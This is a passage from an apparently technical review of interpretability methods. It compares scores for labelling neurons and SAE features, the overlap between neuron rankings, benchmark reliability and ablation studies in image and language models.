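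The results on the bird units support this explanation. Each bird unit's concept is present in at least 5 per cent of images, and AUC with the concept as label fell for every one of these units in both tests. Among the output units of an ImageNet classifier, it fell for only 21 per cent in the missing-labels test.

The 18 scores include a weighted variant of mutual information, which gave inconclusive results, but not the plain version that Knauer and Rodner used. For a perfect unit and a concept in 0.1 per cent of inputs, the same calculation gives a plain mutual information of 0.0114 bits. This falls to 0.0052 bits when half the labels are missing, but only to 0.0094 bits when randomly added labels double the total, so the score is much less sensitive to a label that is too broad than to one that is too narrow.

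A score must pass both tests to be reliable, but it could pass them and still rank an unrelated label first, because the tests only compare the right label with two damaged copies of itself.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Rare concepts also require more labelling, since a small random sample may contain no examples of the concept. Influential studies of language models therefore scored explanations on a mixture of the inputs that activate a unit most and inputs drawn at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this sampling with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. Correlation passes both tests on the full data, but with this sampling it fell for only 60 per cent of units in the extra-labels test.

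The reason is that the sample rarely includes the inputs that would show a label is too broad. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs have the concept and a perfect unit detects it. The 25 top inputs already have the label. Doubling the number of labelled inputs adds the label to about 1 per cent of the others. The chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs gains it is therefore roughly $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22 per cent. If none does, the score can't change. In the simulations, the score fell in a similar 23 per cent of cases at this frequency, and in 3 per cent when the concept was ten times rarer. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations with very high correlations under such sampling could have low F1 scores.

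Sampling the top inputs more heavily is harmless if the calculation corrects for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this with importance sampling. They drew input $i$ with a probability $q_i$ that was higher when both the unit's activation and an image–text model's guess about the concept were unusual. They multiplied the input's contribution to the correlation by $p_i/q_i$, where $p_i$ is its probability under uniform sampling. An input ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling therefore counts a tenth as much. The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same error.

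Wrong labels are a further problem with rare concepts. The paid raters in that study were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If 1 image in 1,000 shows the concept, a single rater with that error rate would produce about 150 false positives for each true positive. The researchers reduced the problem by using Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with the image–text model's prior estimate.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe an SAE feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 per cent of tokens. A uniform sample will probably contain neither, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates appears perfect because it correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any sampled token. They propose drawing one input each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range and asking a language model to rank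 the three by activation, using only the explanation. In a test on 80 synthetic features, this method scored the correct explanation higher than one that swapped the middle and high activations for all 80. Scoring only whether the feature fires did so for at most 22. The swap didn't change which inputs made the feature fire, so the test doesn't show whether the method can detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad.

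### Finding the right label among many

The second kind of test in NeuronEval uses units with known labels more directly. It scores every unit-concept pair, ranks all the pairs together, and measures whether the correct pairs come first. It summarises the result with AUPRC, this time with correct pairs as the positives. A value of 1 means every correct pair outranks every incorrect one. Random scores give a value near 0, because with 1,000 units and 1,000 concepts only one pair in 1,000 is correct.

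Results differ widely across the ten settings, so the table shows three individual settings as well as the average. The first uses the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier and their classes, the second adds 400 broader classes with a unit for each, and the third uses the units trained to detect bird features.

| Score | ImageNet classes | With broader classes | Bird features | Average of ten settings |
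|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| AUC, activation as label | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| AUC, concept as label | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Precision (the paper's "recall") | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
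| Spearman correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

When no two concepts overlap, almost any score finds the right pairs. The broader classes bring back the problem from the pets example. Precision falls from nearly 1 to 0.08, because a unit for beagles now also gets a near-perfect score for "dog" and "animal". The difference of means falls to 0.19, probably because of the opposite error. A unit for dogs activates about as strongly on beagles as on other dogs, so "beagle" gets almost the same score as "dog". A real search over concepts nearly always includes some that overlap, so the second column is more informative than the first.

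Correlation has the best average, probably beating IoU because it uses the full range of activations. IoU reduces each activation to on or off, and one threshold rarely suits every unit. The researchers could tune the threshold on units with known labels, which gave IoU an advantage it would not have on hidden units, where no such labels are available.

Cosine similarity does almost as well, but it depends on the units' average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird units, the cosine similarity score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other score changed. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so it need not mean anything. The researchers recommend correlation instead.

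These results are better evidence about choosing a label for a unit than about choosing a unit for a concept. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests keep the unit fixed and change the label. The second test pools all the pairs, so a perfect result would mean that the right unit also comes first for every concept, but an average of 0.88 doesn't show how often it does.

### The case for AUC over IoU

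AUC with the concept as label does worse than IoU in most of these tests. Two years earlier, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* that AUC was the better choice. Their method, INVERT, gives a unit the label with the highest AUC, and the label may combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They preferred AUC because it needs only one label per image and works for any unit, whereas Network Dissection's version of IoU needs masks that mark which pixels show each concept and applies mainly to convolutional channels. They also argued that the winning label's IoU is often so small that it might be due to chance, while AUC is equivalent to the statistic of a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test.

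Bykov and colleagues then compared INVERT and Network Dissection on output units. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right label for 73 to 87 per cent of units, and Network Dissection for about 19 per cent. This gap probably reflects the masks more than the formula. A classifier's output unit gives one number for the whole image, so it has no activation map to compare with a mask, and the researchers had to make the masks from bounding boxes. On two models that do produce maps, INVERT scored 99 and 95 per cent, and Network Dissection scored 95 per cent on both. In NeuronEval, which used whole-image labels, IoU was almost perfect on the output units of another ImageNet classifier and did better than AUC.

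Their best-known example is unit 205 in the third layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. Its label is "car" if one maximises IoU and "ocean" if one maximises AUC. The IoU for "ocean" is zero, yet pictures of the ocean are among those that activate the unit most. This can happen because IoU counts only positions above a high threshold, while INVERT, which uses AUC, averages over the whole activation map. A moderate response across an entire picture can raise the average without exceeding the threshold at any position.

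For this unit, "ocean" is the more informative label. Across its layer, labels chosen by IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, close to chance. But their average IoU was 0.012, with little variation between units, and Bau and colleagues required more than 0.04 before calling a unit a detector. Under that rule, most units in the layer, probably including unit 205, would get no label. The example therefore shows that the highest IoU can be meaningless when it is very low, but not that a high IoU is misleading.

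AUC has the opposite weakness. Bykov and colleagues themselves report that the highest AUC usually goes to a single narrow class. For one vehicle unit, the label "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96. When they required the label to cover at least 1 per cent of images, the best label was roughly "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", with an AUC of 0.82. They recommend setting such a minimum to get broader labels, but the label then depends partly on the minimum chosen.

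A unit can also have a high AUC despite many false alarms, as unit A does in the four-unit example. If 0.1 per cent of inputs contain a concept, a unit that fires on all of them and on 1 per cent of the others has an AUC of 0.995. But ten out of every eleven inputs that activate it lack the concept, and its IoU is 0.09.

A later comparison favours INVERT. In the crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues also used a model to predict which images show each label, then measured how well those predictions correlated with the unit's activation. On a layer of ResNet-50, the correlation averaged 0.19 for INVERT's single-concept labels and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. On a layer of a vision transformer, the averages were 0.13 and 0.03. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two methods chose from different lists of concepts, and Network Dissection's list lacked many of the animal species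 that these classifiers learn to recognise.

The amount of data matters too. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on the sampling error of several scores. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the errors of accuracy and AUC on $n$ inputs are no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p(1-p)n}}$$

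respectively, where AUC has the concept as its label. The formula for IoU is the same as for accuracy, except that $n$ counts only inputs where the unit is active or the concept present. For 50,000 images, a concept in 0.1 per cent of them and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.006 for accuracy and 0.19 for AUC. For IoU it is about 0.03 if the unit is active on 5 per cent of images. These are worst-case limits, but simulations by Yan and colleagues also found that AUC and recall converge much more slowly than IoU and precision when the concept is rare.

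A small sampling error doesn't make a score useful. Accuracy has the smallest limit on sampling error of the three scores, but it fails both label tests. At this frequency, deleting half of a perfect unit's labels changes accuracy by 0.0005, a twelfth of its possible sampling error.

AUC is a reasonable choice for common concepts, or where no masks exist. For rare concepts, IoU is better for detecting false alarms, provided that the threshold suits the unit and the IoU isn't close to zero. Correlation did better than both on average in NeuronEval, and it needs neither masks nor a threshold.

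### From output units to hidden units

Most of this evidence comes from output units or from units trained to detect a given concept. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units, which researchers usually want to explain, may differ systematically from these. Their label tests included two hidden layers, where the correct concept is unknown, so they used the concept with the highest IoU instead. This gives IoU an advantage in those two settings. The results for output units and simulated units agree, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on that choice.

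The right label for a hidden unit may also be missing from the list of candidates. Bykov and colleagues found that the best ImageNet label for one hidden unit was "African chameleon". After they added 100 images with watermarks, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Changing the scoring formula could not have produced this label, because the original list didn't include it.

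None of the tests shows whether a network uses a unit, because their scores are all observational. Oikarinen and colleagues say that perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework is that it explains only what activates a unit. This matters little for an output unit, whose activation is the model's answer. For a hidden unit with a well-supported label, determining whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

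## How far ranked lists of neurons and features overlap

Nobody knows the correct label for most hidden neurons, so researchers usually can't check a ranking against the right answer, but they can compare it with other rankings of the same neurons. Lists made with different scores overlap far more than random lists do, but many pairs share less than half their members. Some researchers treat the neurons that appear on several lists as the most trustworthy.

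### Three rankings of the same 768 neurons

In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first, Linear, trains one linear probe on all the neurons and ranks them by the average size of their weights. The second, Gaussian, assumes that activations follow a bell curve for each value of an attribute. It picks the neuron that best predicts the attribute on its own, then the neuron that most improves the prediction when combined with the first, and so on. The third, Probeless, ranks neurons by the difference of means. They ranked neurons for 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 settings, each with 768 neurons to rank.

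In every setting, the three top-100 lists had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected from three random lists. Linear and Probeless usually overlapped most. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable, because both methods look for neurons that separate the values of the attribute. Gaussian selects each neuron for what it adds to those already chosen, so it is unlikely to pick a near-duplicate.

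To find out which list was best, Antverg and Belinkov trained classifiers on the top neurons. They paired every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, whereas earlier studies had usually tested each ranking with the probe that produced it. They also added a random ranking and a reversed copy of each original. In almost half the settings, all three rankings beat the random one, which beat all the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the other settings, one probe did better with a random or reversed list than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe won in some of these settings and the linear probe in others.

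Both outcomes have explanations largely unrelated to the quality of the lists. When the researchers gave each word a random label, which the probes could learn only by memorising, the Gaussian probe memorised more. It did surprisingly well in most of the part-of-speech settings, which contain many words from small, fixed classes, such as pronouns, that are easy to memorise. It did badly where few of the informative neurons had bell-shaped activations.

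Keeping the probe fixed gives a fairer comparison of the lists. The linear probe was more accurate with Gaussian's list than with its own when it used a small number of neurons, but its own list was better when it used more. Probeless's list usually came third.

### Steering with the top-ranked neurons

These tests measure the information in neurons, so Antverg and Belinkov also changed the top neurons in English, Spanish and French and recorded which word the model then predicted. In most settings, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. The results did not differ clearly between rankings.

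They had more success with a form of steering. To move a word from one value of an attribute, $z$, to another, $z'$, they changed each selected neuron $j$ by

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\bigr)$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the neuron's mean activation on words with value $z$. The multiplier $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. The steering succeeded if the model predicted a different form of the same word, such as "made" for "makes". An unrelated word such as "prepared" counted as an error but not as a success.

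For Spanish gender in layer 2, steering the top 50 Probeless neurons succeeded for 37 per cent of words and caused errors on 49 per cent. Zeroing the same 50 neurons never succeeded and caused errors on 1 per cent.

Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 settings in multilingual BERT, usually with fewer neurons than the other methods. For grammatical number in Spanish in layer 12, Probeless reached 40 per cent with 80 neurons, Linear 23 per cent with 150, and Gaussian 16 per cent with 140. The results were closer in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless came first in 11 settings, Linear in 8, and the two tied in 5.

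Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. However, their steering formula favors Probeless because it moves each neuron in proportion to its difference of means, which is also what Probeless ranks by. When an attribute has two values, Probeless therefore selects exactly the neurons that the formula will move furthest. Some of its lead may come from larger changes to the activations, which would also help explain why it caused more errors of other kinds. Zeroing doesn't favor Probeless in this way, but it had too little effect to confirm or refute their conclusion.

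The results for Gaussian are better evidence that the most informative neurons aren't always the ones the model uses most. Gaussian's list was the most informative for small sets of neurons, but it usually came last in the steering tests. Linear did better than Gaussian in most settings, even though the steering formula doesn't obviously favour Linear.

### Six methods and the 60 per cent figure

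In 2023, Fan and colleagues extended the comparison to six methods and three models: BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. The methods were Probeless, IoU, Gaussian and three linear probes that differ in their penalty. Lasso uses the L1 penalty, Ridge uses L2, and LCA (linguistic correlation analysis) uses both. LCA is essentially the method that Antverg and Belinkov call Linear. Fan and colleagues compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in each layer for concepts such as parts of speech.

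According to the paper's abstract, the methods share over 60 per cent of their rankings when identifying important neurons, but only the most similar pairs overlap that much. In BERT, overlap reached 66 per cent for Probeless and LCA and 64 per cent for LCA and Lasso, but no more than 30 per cent for Probeless and IoU. Each method's average Jaccard overlap with the others in BERT ranges from 0.09 for Gaussian to 0.27 for Probeless, compared with 0.02 for random lists.

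The percentages and the averages also appear to be on different scales. The paper's formula for comparing two methods counts the neurons on both lists, so 66 per cent would be a shared fraction. The equivalent Jaccard overlap is

$$J = \frac{0.66}{2 - 0.66} = 0.49$$

Another experiment in the paper gives a direct check, because Fan and colleagues scored some methods against one other method at a time. With only one method for comparison, the score is the Jaccard overlap of the two lists.

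| | LCA | Lasso | Ridge | IoU | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| LCA | | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Lasso | | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Ridge | | | | 0.16 | not given |
| IoU | | | | | 0.09 |

A shared fraction of 60 per cent corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.43. Only the three pairs formed by Probeless, LCA and Lasso exceed that overlap. Those three pairs average 0.50, and the other 11 average 0.18.

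The percentages may be Jaccard overlaps. Random lists of these lengths should share 3.9 per cent of their neurons on average, but the paper reports less than 3 per cent for its random baseline, which is closer to the 2 per cent expected for Jaccard overlap. If the percentages are Jaccard overlaps, Probeless and LCA shared about 80 per cent of their neurons where they overlapped most. The 60 per cent figure would still not describe a typical pair.

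Overlap also depends on the model. The averages for individual methods ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 across the layers of RoBERTa, and from 0.18 to 0.44 across those of XLM-R.

Lasso and Ridge train the same kind of probe on the same data and differ only in the penalty, yet their Jaccard overlap is only 0.24, which means that they share about 38 per cent of their neurons. The likely reason is that many neurons are near-duplicates, which the L1 and L2 penalties treat differently. Two lists can therefore contain much the same information in different neurons. The low overlap would matter much more for a claim about which neurons encode something than for a claim about what the layer encodes.

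### Whether agreement shows that a ranking is right

Fan and colleagues propose evaluating ranking methods by how well they agree with one another, since there is no known correct list of neurons to compare against. They hypothesize that neurons found by several methods are more informative than others. Their main score, NeuronVote, gives each neuron points for its position on each of the other methods' lists, combines these points into one consensus list, and measures the Jaccard overlap between that list and the list from the method being tested. In BERT, Probeless scored highest at 0.53, and Gaussian scored lowest at 0.17.

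Agreement between methods is good evidence when each method is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. Independence is doubtful here because all six methods use the same activations and labels, so a flaw in the data can cause the same mistake in all of them. For example, proper nouns in English begin with a capital letter, so a neuron that responds to capital letters could rank near the top of all six lists for "proper noun", and comparing the lists would not reveal the mistake.

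Fan and colleagues warn that a group of methods with nearly identical rankings could lower the score of any method that differs. A new method that found a different but equally valid set of neurons would also score badly. They hope to limit the problem by including many theoretically different methods, and they recommend comparing methods in pairs to find such groups.

Their own results contain a group of this kind. Probeless, LCA and Lasso overlap much more with one another than with the rest, and have the three highest NeuronVote scores in BERT. The researchers compared Probeless with LCA using all 15 possible panels drawn from the other four methods. Probeless scored higher with 12 of them, so its lead over LCA doesn't depend on one particular panel. LCA scored higher with the other three, all of which included Lasso, the method most similar to LCA. With Lasso as the only voter, LCA scored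 0.52 and Probeless 0.45.

Fan and colleagues propose a new method, MeanSelect, which divides the difference of means by the range of the neuron's activations on the concept. It scored between 0.40 and 0.48 in the three BERT layers tested, and the researchers treat this score as a measure of confidence in the method. But MeanSelect is a rescaled version of Probeless, one of the methods used as voters, and its list overlaps most with that of Probeless, so some of its high score was guaranteed.

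Some other tests rank the methods differently. When Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on the selected neurons, Ridge had the highest accuracy for every list length, although its NeuronVote score was well below those of Probeless, LCA and Lasso. They argue that this test favours methods that resemble the classifier, which could explain Ridge's lead. That explanation fits Gaussian less well. Gaussian came last in the vote, but Antverg and Belinkov found that a linear probe did better with a small number of neurons chosen by Gaussian than with its own choices. The steering tests match the vote, with Probeless first and Gaussian last, but they have the built-in advantage for Probeless described above.

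If a neuron ranks near the top under Probeless, LCA and IoU, it is unlikely to be there only because one penalty arbitrarily favored it over near-duplicate neurons or because one threshold was badly chosen, though its rank may still be an artifact of the dataset.

### When several scores select the same misleading features

Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by comparing activations on text that contains step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features found this way respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "let".

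They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference of means divided by the typical standard deviation within the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{s_{pooled}}$$

When the two groups are the same size, Cohen's $d$ ranks features in the same order as the correlation $r$, because $r = d/\sqrt{d^2 + 4}$. The top 100 features became candidates for further tests.

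The first test changed the input text. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most, inserted a few of them into ordinary passages in eight ways, and compared the activations with those on unaltered passages. They counted a feature as token-driven to some degree if the most effective insertion method raised its activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and as strongly token-driven if the increase was at least 0.8.

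The 14 main configurations combined three models, several layers and two collections of reasoning text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates in each were token-driven to some degree. In three further models, the range was 43 to 83 per cent.

To check whether the choice of score mattered, the researchers repeated the procedure in one layer of the model Gemma-3-4B with two other scores, AUC and a frequency ratio. The ratio measures how many times more often a feature is active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. The paper describes the overlap between the three top-100 lists as substantial, and the test results were similar.

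| Score used for the ranking | Strongly token-driven | Token-driven to any degree | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's *d* | 63 | 90 | 10 |
| AUC | 59 | 95 | 5 |
| Frequency ratio | 65 | 96 | 4 |

In the second test, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each remaining feature might be detecting. As counterexamples, it wrote non-reasoning passages meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning passages meant not to. One feature responded to sentences that state a purpose and then a first step, and it fired on a passage about tourists who must cross a jungle to reach some ruins. Across the main configurations, Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. The remaining features on the AUC and frequency-ratio lists also failed.

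The criteria were strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions and also made the final classification. A feature that failed could still be a useful statistical sign of reasoning, and the candidates separated the two kinds of text fairly well. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model might represent reasoning across many features at once, which tests of single features would miss. Still, the results show that a high score on all three measures was weak evidence that a feature represented reasoning itself.

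Some of the agreement between the scores came from filtering the features before ranking them. Whichever score they ranked by, the researchers first discarded every feature with a Cohen's $d$ below 0.3 or an AUC below 0.6. All three lists were drawn from the same reduced pool, so more overlap would be expected by chance. In one configuration with Gemma-2-9B, the list contained only 78 features, apparently because no others passed the filter, so any score would have selected the same features.

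Changing the reasoning text replaced most of the top 100 features. One collection contained difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other contained general questions with explanations. Across six combinations of model and layer, the two top-100 lists shared between 11 and 32 features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.06 to 0.19. They shared 16 in the layer used to compare the three scores. Chance alone would give an overlap of less than one feature, but the lists still differed enough to suggest that many features were specific to one collection's style or subject.

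Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why SAE features might respond to accompanying words. Suppose that an activation during reasoning has two parts, a fixed cue of strength $a$ in one direction and variable content of overall strength $b$ spread evenly over $m$ other directions. Suppose also that the autoencoder has a feature for every one of these directions. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ reduces every feature's activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps an activation of $a - \lambda/2$. The expected squared size of the variable content that survives is at most

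$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $m = 100$, the cue keeps 75 per cent of its activation. At most 1.4 per cent of the squared size of the variable content remains, because each of its 100 pieces is small and most fall below the cut-off. The researchers present the calculation as motivation for their tests. It leaves out how real autoencoders learn their features, but it explains how a feature could separate reasoning from other text by detecting only the cue.

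Steering with each of the top three features from one layer of Gemma-3-12B didn't improve the model's accuracy on mathematics or science questions. The paper describes the changes as minimal, but one feature cut accuracy on the science questions from 38 to 14 per cent. This drop doesn't show that the feature takes part in reasoning, because the experiment used only one steering strength and strong steering can disrupt a model for many reasons.

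### Rankings of whole autoencoders

The choice of score also affects which autoencoders researchers use to find features. SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks, scores a whole autoencoder in several ways. Some scores measure how well a few features identify a concept, while others measure the effect of ablating features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how closely these scores agree.

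The first comparison used four autoencoders that differed greatly, with two designs and two levels of sparsity. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different scores was 0.44. The second used four versions of one design that differed in a single training setting, and the average correlation was 0.08, so one score's ranking of the autoencoders gave almost no information about another's. Researchers developing new autoencoders often need to make the second kind of comparison.

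With only four autoencoders, the correlation between any two scores is very imprecise. Two random rankings of four items have a correlation of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. In one benchmark, the ranking of the similar autoencoders by how well one feature identifies a concept had a correlation of −0.4 with the ranking by how well ten features do, which could easily be chance. The averages are more reliable because they cover many pairs of scores, drawn from 30 scores in the first comparison and 17 in the second. But many of these scores are variants of one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent scores would.

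Noise explains much of the disagreement about similar autoencoders. Chanin trained each of the four versions three times from different random starting points and calculated 34 scores. On nine of the scores, a different version came first each time. The choice of version accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven scores, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. More training runs would reduce this disagreement.

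Chanin also tested some of the benchmarks on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which makes it possible to measure how closely an autoencoder's features match the true ones. Scores based on identifying concepts with a few features generally rose as the match improved, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the autoencoders could be expected to capture at least partly.

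Two ablation-based benchmarks did much worse. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether ablating features removes a misleading cue from a biased probe. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the features for one class damages the probe for that class more than the probes for others. At its standard setting of ten ablated features, SCR scored a perfect autoencoder lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores had almost no correlation with match quality at that setting.

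SCR and TPP both derive from the same earlier research on ablating features. With 500 ablated features, both scores fell as autoencoders trained on a real language model, while reconstruction error improved. The falling scores would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse, and Chanin recommends using neither score.

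## Ablation experiments on highly scored neurons and attention heads

Ablation directly tests an observational score. Researchers rank a network's components by the score, remove the top ones, and check whether performance falls more than when they remove other components. In both image classifiers and language models, the result has depended heavily on how researchers measured performance and which other components they removed at the same time.

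### Class-selective units and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran this test on three kinds of image classifier. One was a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), one an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and one a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each unit by its class selectivity:

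$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The activations in these networks are never negative, so the score runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

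Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero, treating a whole convolutional channel as a unit, and measured how much the network's loss (its prediction error) rose on test images. In the digit network, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Scoring units by mutual information gave similar results. The researchers concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, although they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as edges or textures.

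Part of the explanation may be that selectivity doesn't depend on the overall size of a unit's activations. A unit that averages 0.01 on one class and 0 on the rest has a selectivity of 1, while a unit that averages 10 on one class and 5 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.33. Setting the first unit to zero changes almost nothing unless its weight in the next layer is very large. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues found in their own classifiers that the neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on it (*Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, 2020).

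### Damage to single classes

An average over all classes can hide severe damage to a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

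Removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point in the three layers tested. But for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some class will always lose the most accuracy, even by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also tried removing random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer. Removing a random direction generally hurt the worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did, which suggests that the network concentrates information about particular classes in particular units.

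Removing a group of ten units cut accuracy on a chosen class by more than 40 per cent on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. However, the ten units were chosen because removing each one hurt that class most. The experiment therefore shows that a class can depend on a few units, but not that a selectivity ranking would find them.

A unit's selectivity is a weak guide to how much damage ablating it does. Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation between selectivity and the largest accuracy drop on any class as particularly strong. But Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the size of that correlation at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak, because many highly selective units were unimportant even for single classes.

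Selectivity is much better at predicting which class ablation will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for every class. On two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38 per cent of units, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guesses among 365 classes. Using IoU with visual concepts worked about as well, at 39 per cent. These scores are therefore useful evidence of what a unit contributes, but little evidence of how much the network needs it.

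### Rankings within and across layers

Removing one unit at a time can miss units with duplicates, as the earlier example of R and S showed. Amjad, Liu and Geiger therefore used cumulative ablation in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018). They ranked the neurons by a score, removed more and more of them in that order, and tracked the classification error. Their fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons for images of digits or clothing, and four larger hidden layers for CIFAR-10. To reduce noise, they averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs.

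One experiment ranked the neurons in a digit-recognition network by their mutual information with the class. When all the neurons were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage.

The reversal occurs because both information and importance differ between layers. A neuron in the first layer usually carries little information about the class by itself, but later layers build on it. Neurons in later layers carry more information, but many of them are redundant. Suppose two first-layer neurons carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two second-layer neurons carry 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and removing them lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters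 more, but across both layers the two most informative neurons matter least. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues use this to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation. Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlation between selectivity and damage within each layer. They found a negative correlation mainly in early layers and none in later ones, so separating the layers did not reveal a positive link. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, may account for some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link in their own networks that used it.

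Redundancy also limits what a ranking can show within a layer. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons before the network could no longer classify images, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. Conversely, a ranking can miss neurons that are informative only together. If a class is present exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off, each neuron can have zero mutual information with the class while the pair identifies it perfectly. Mutual information would then rank both last, even though the network may need both.

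### Units that probes use well

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each layer and target class, they divided the units into four levels of selectivity, measured as the difference between mean activation on the target class and on other classes. They then split each level into four by overall activation, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They trained a linear probe on each group to identify the class. Then they set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

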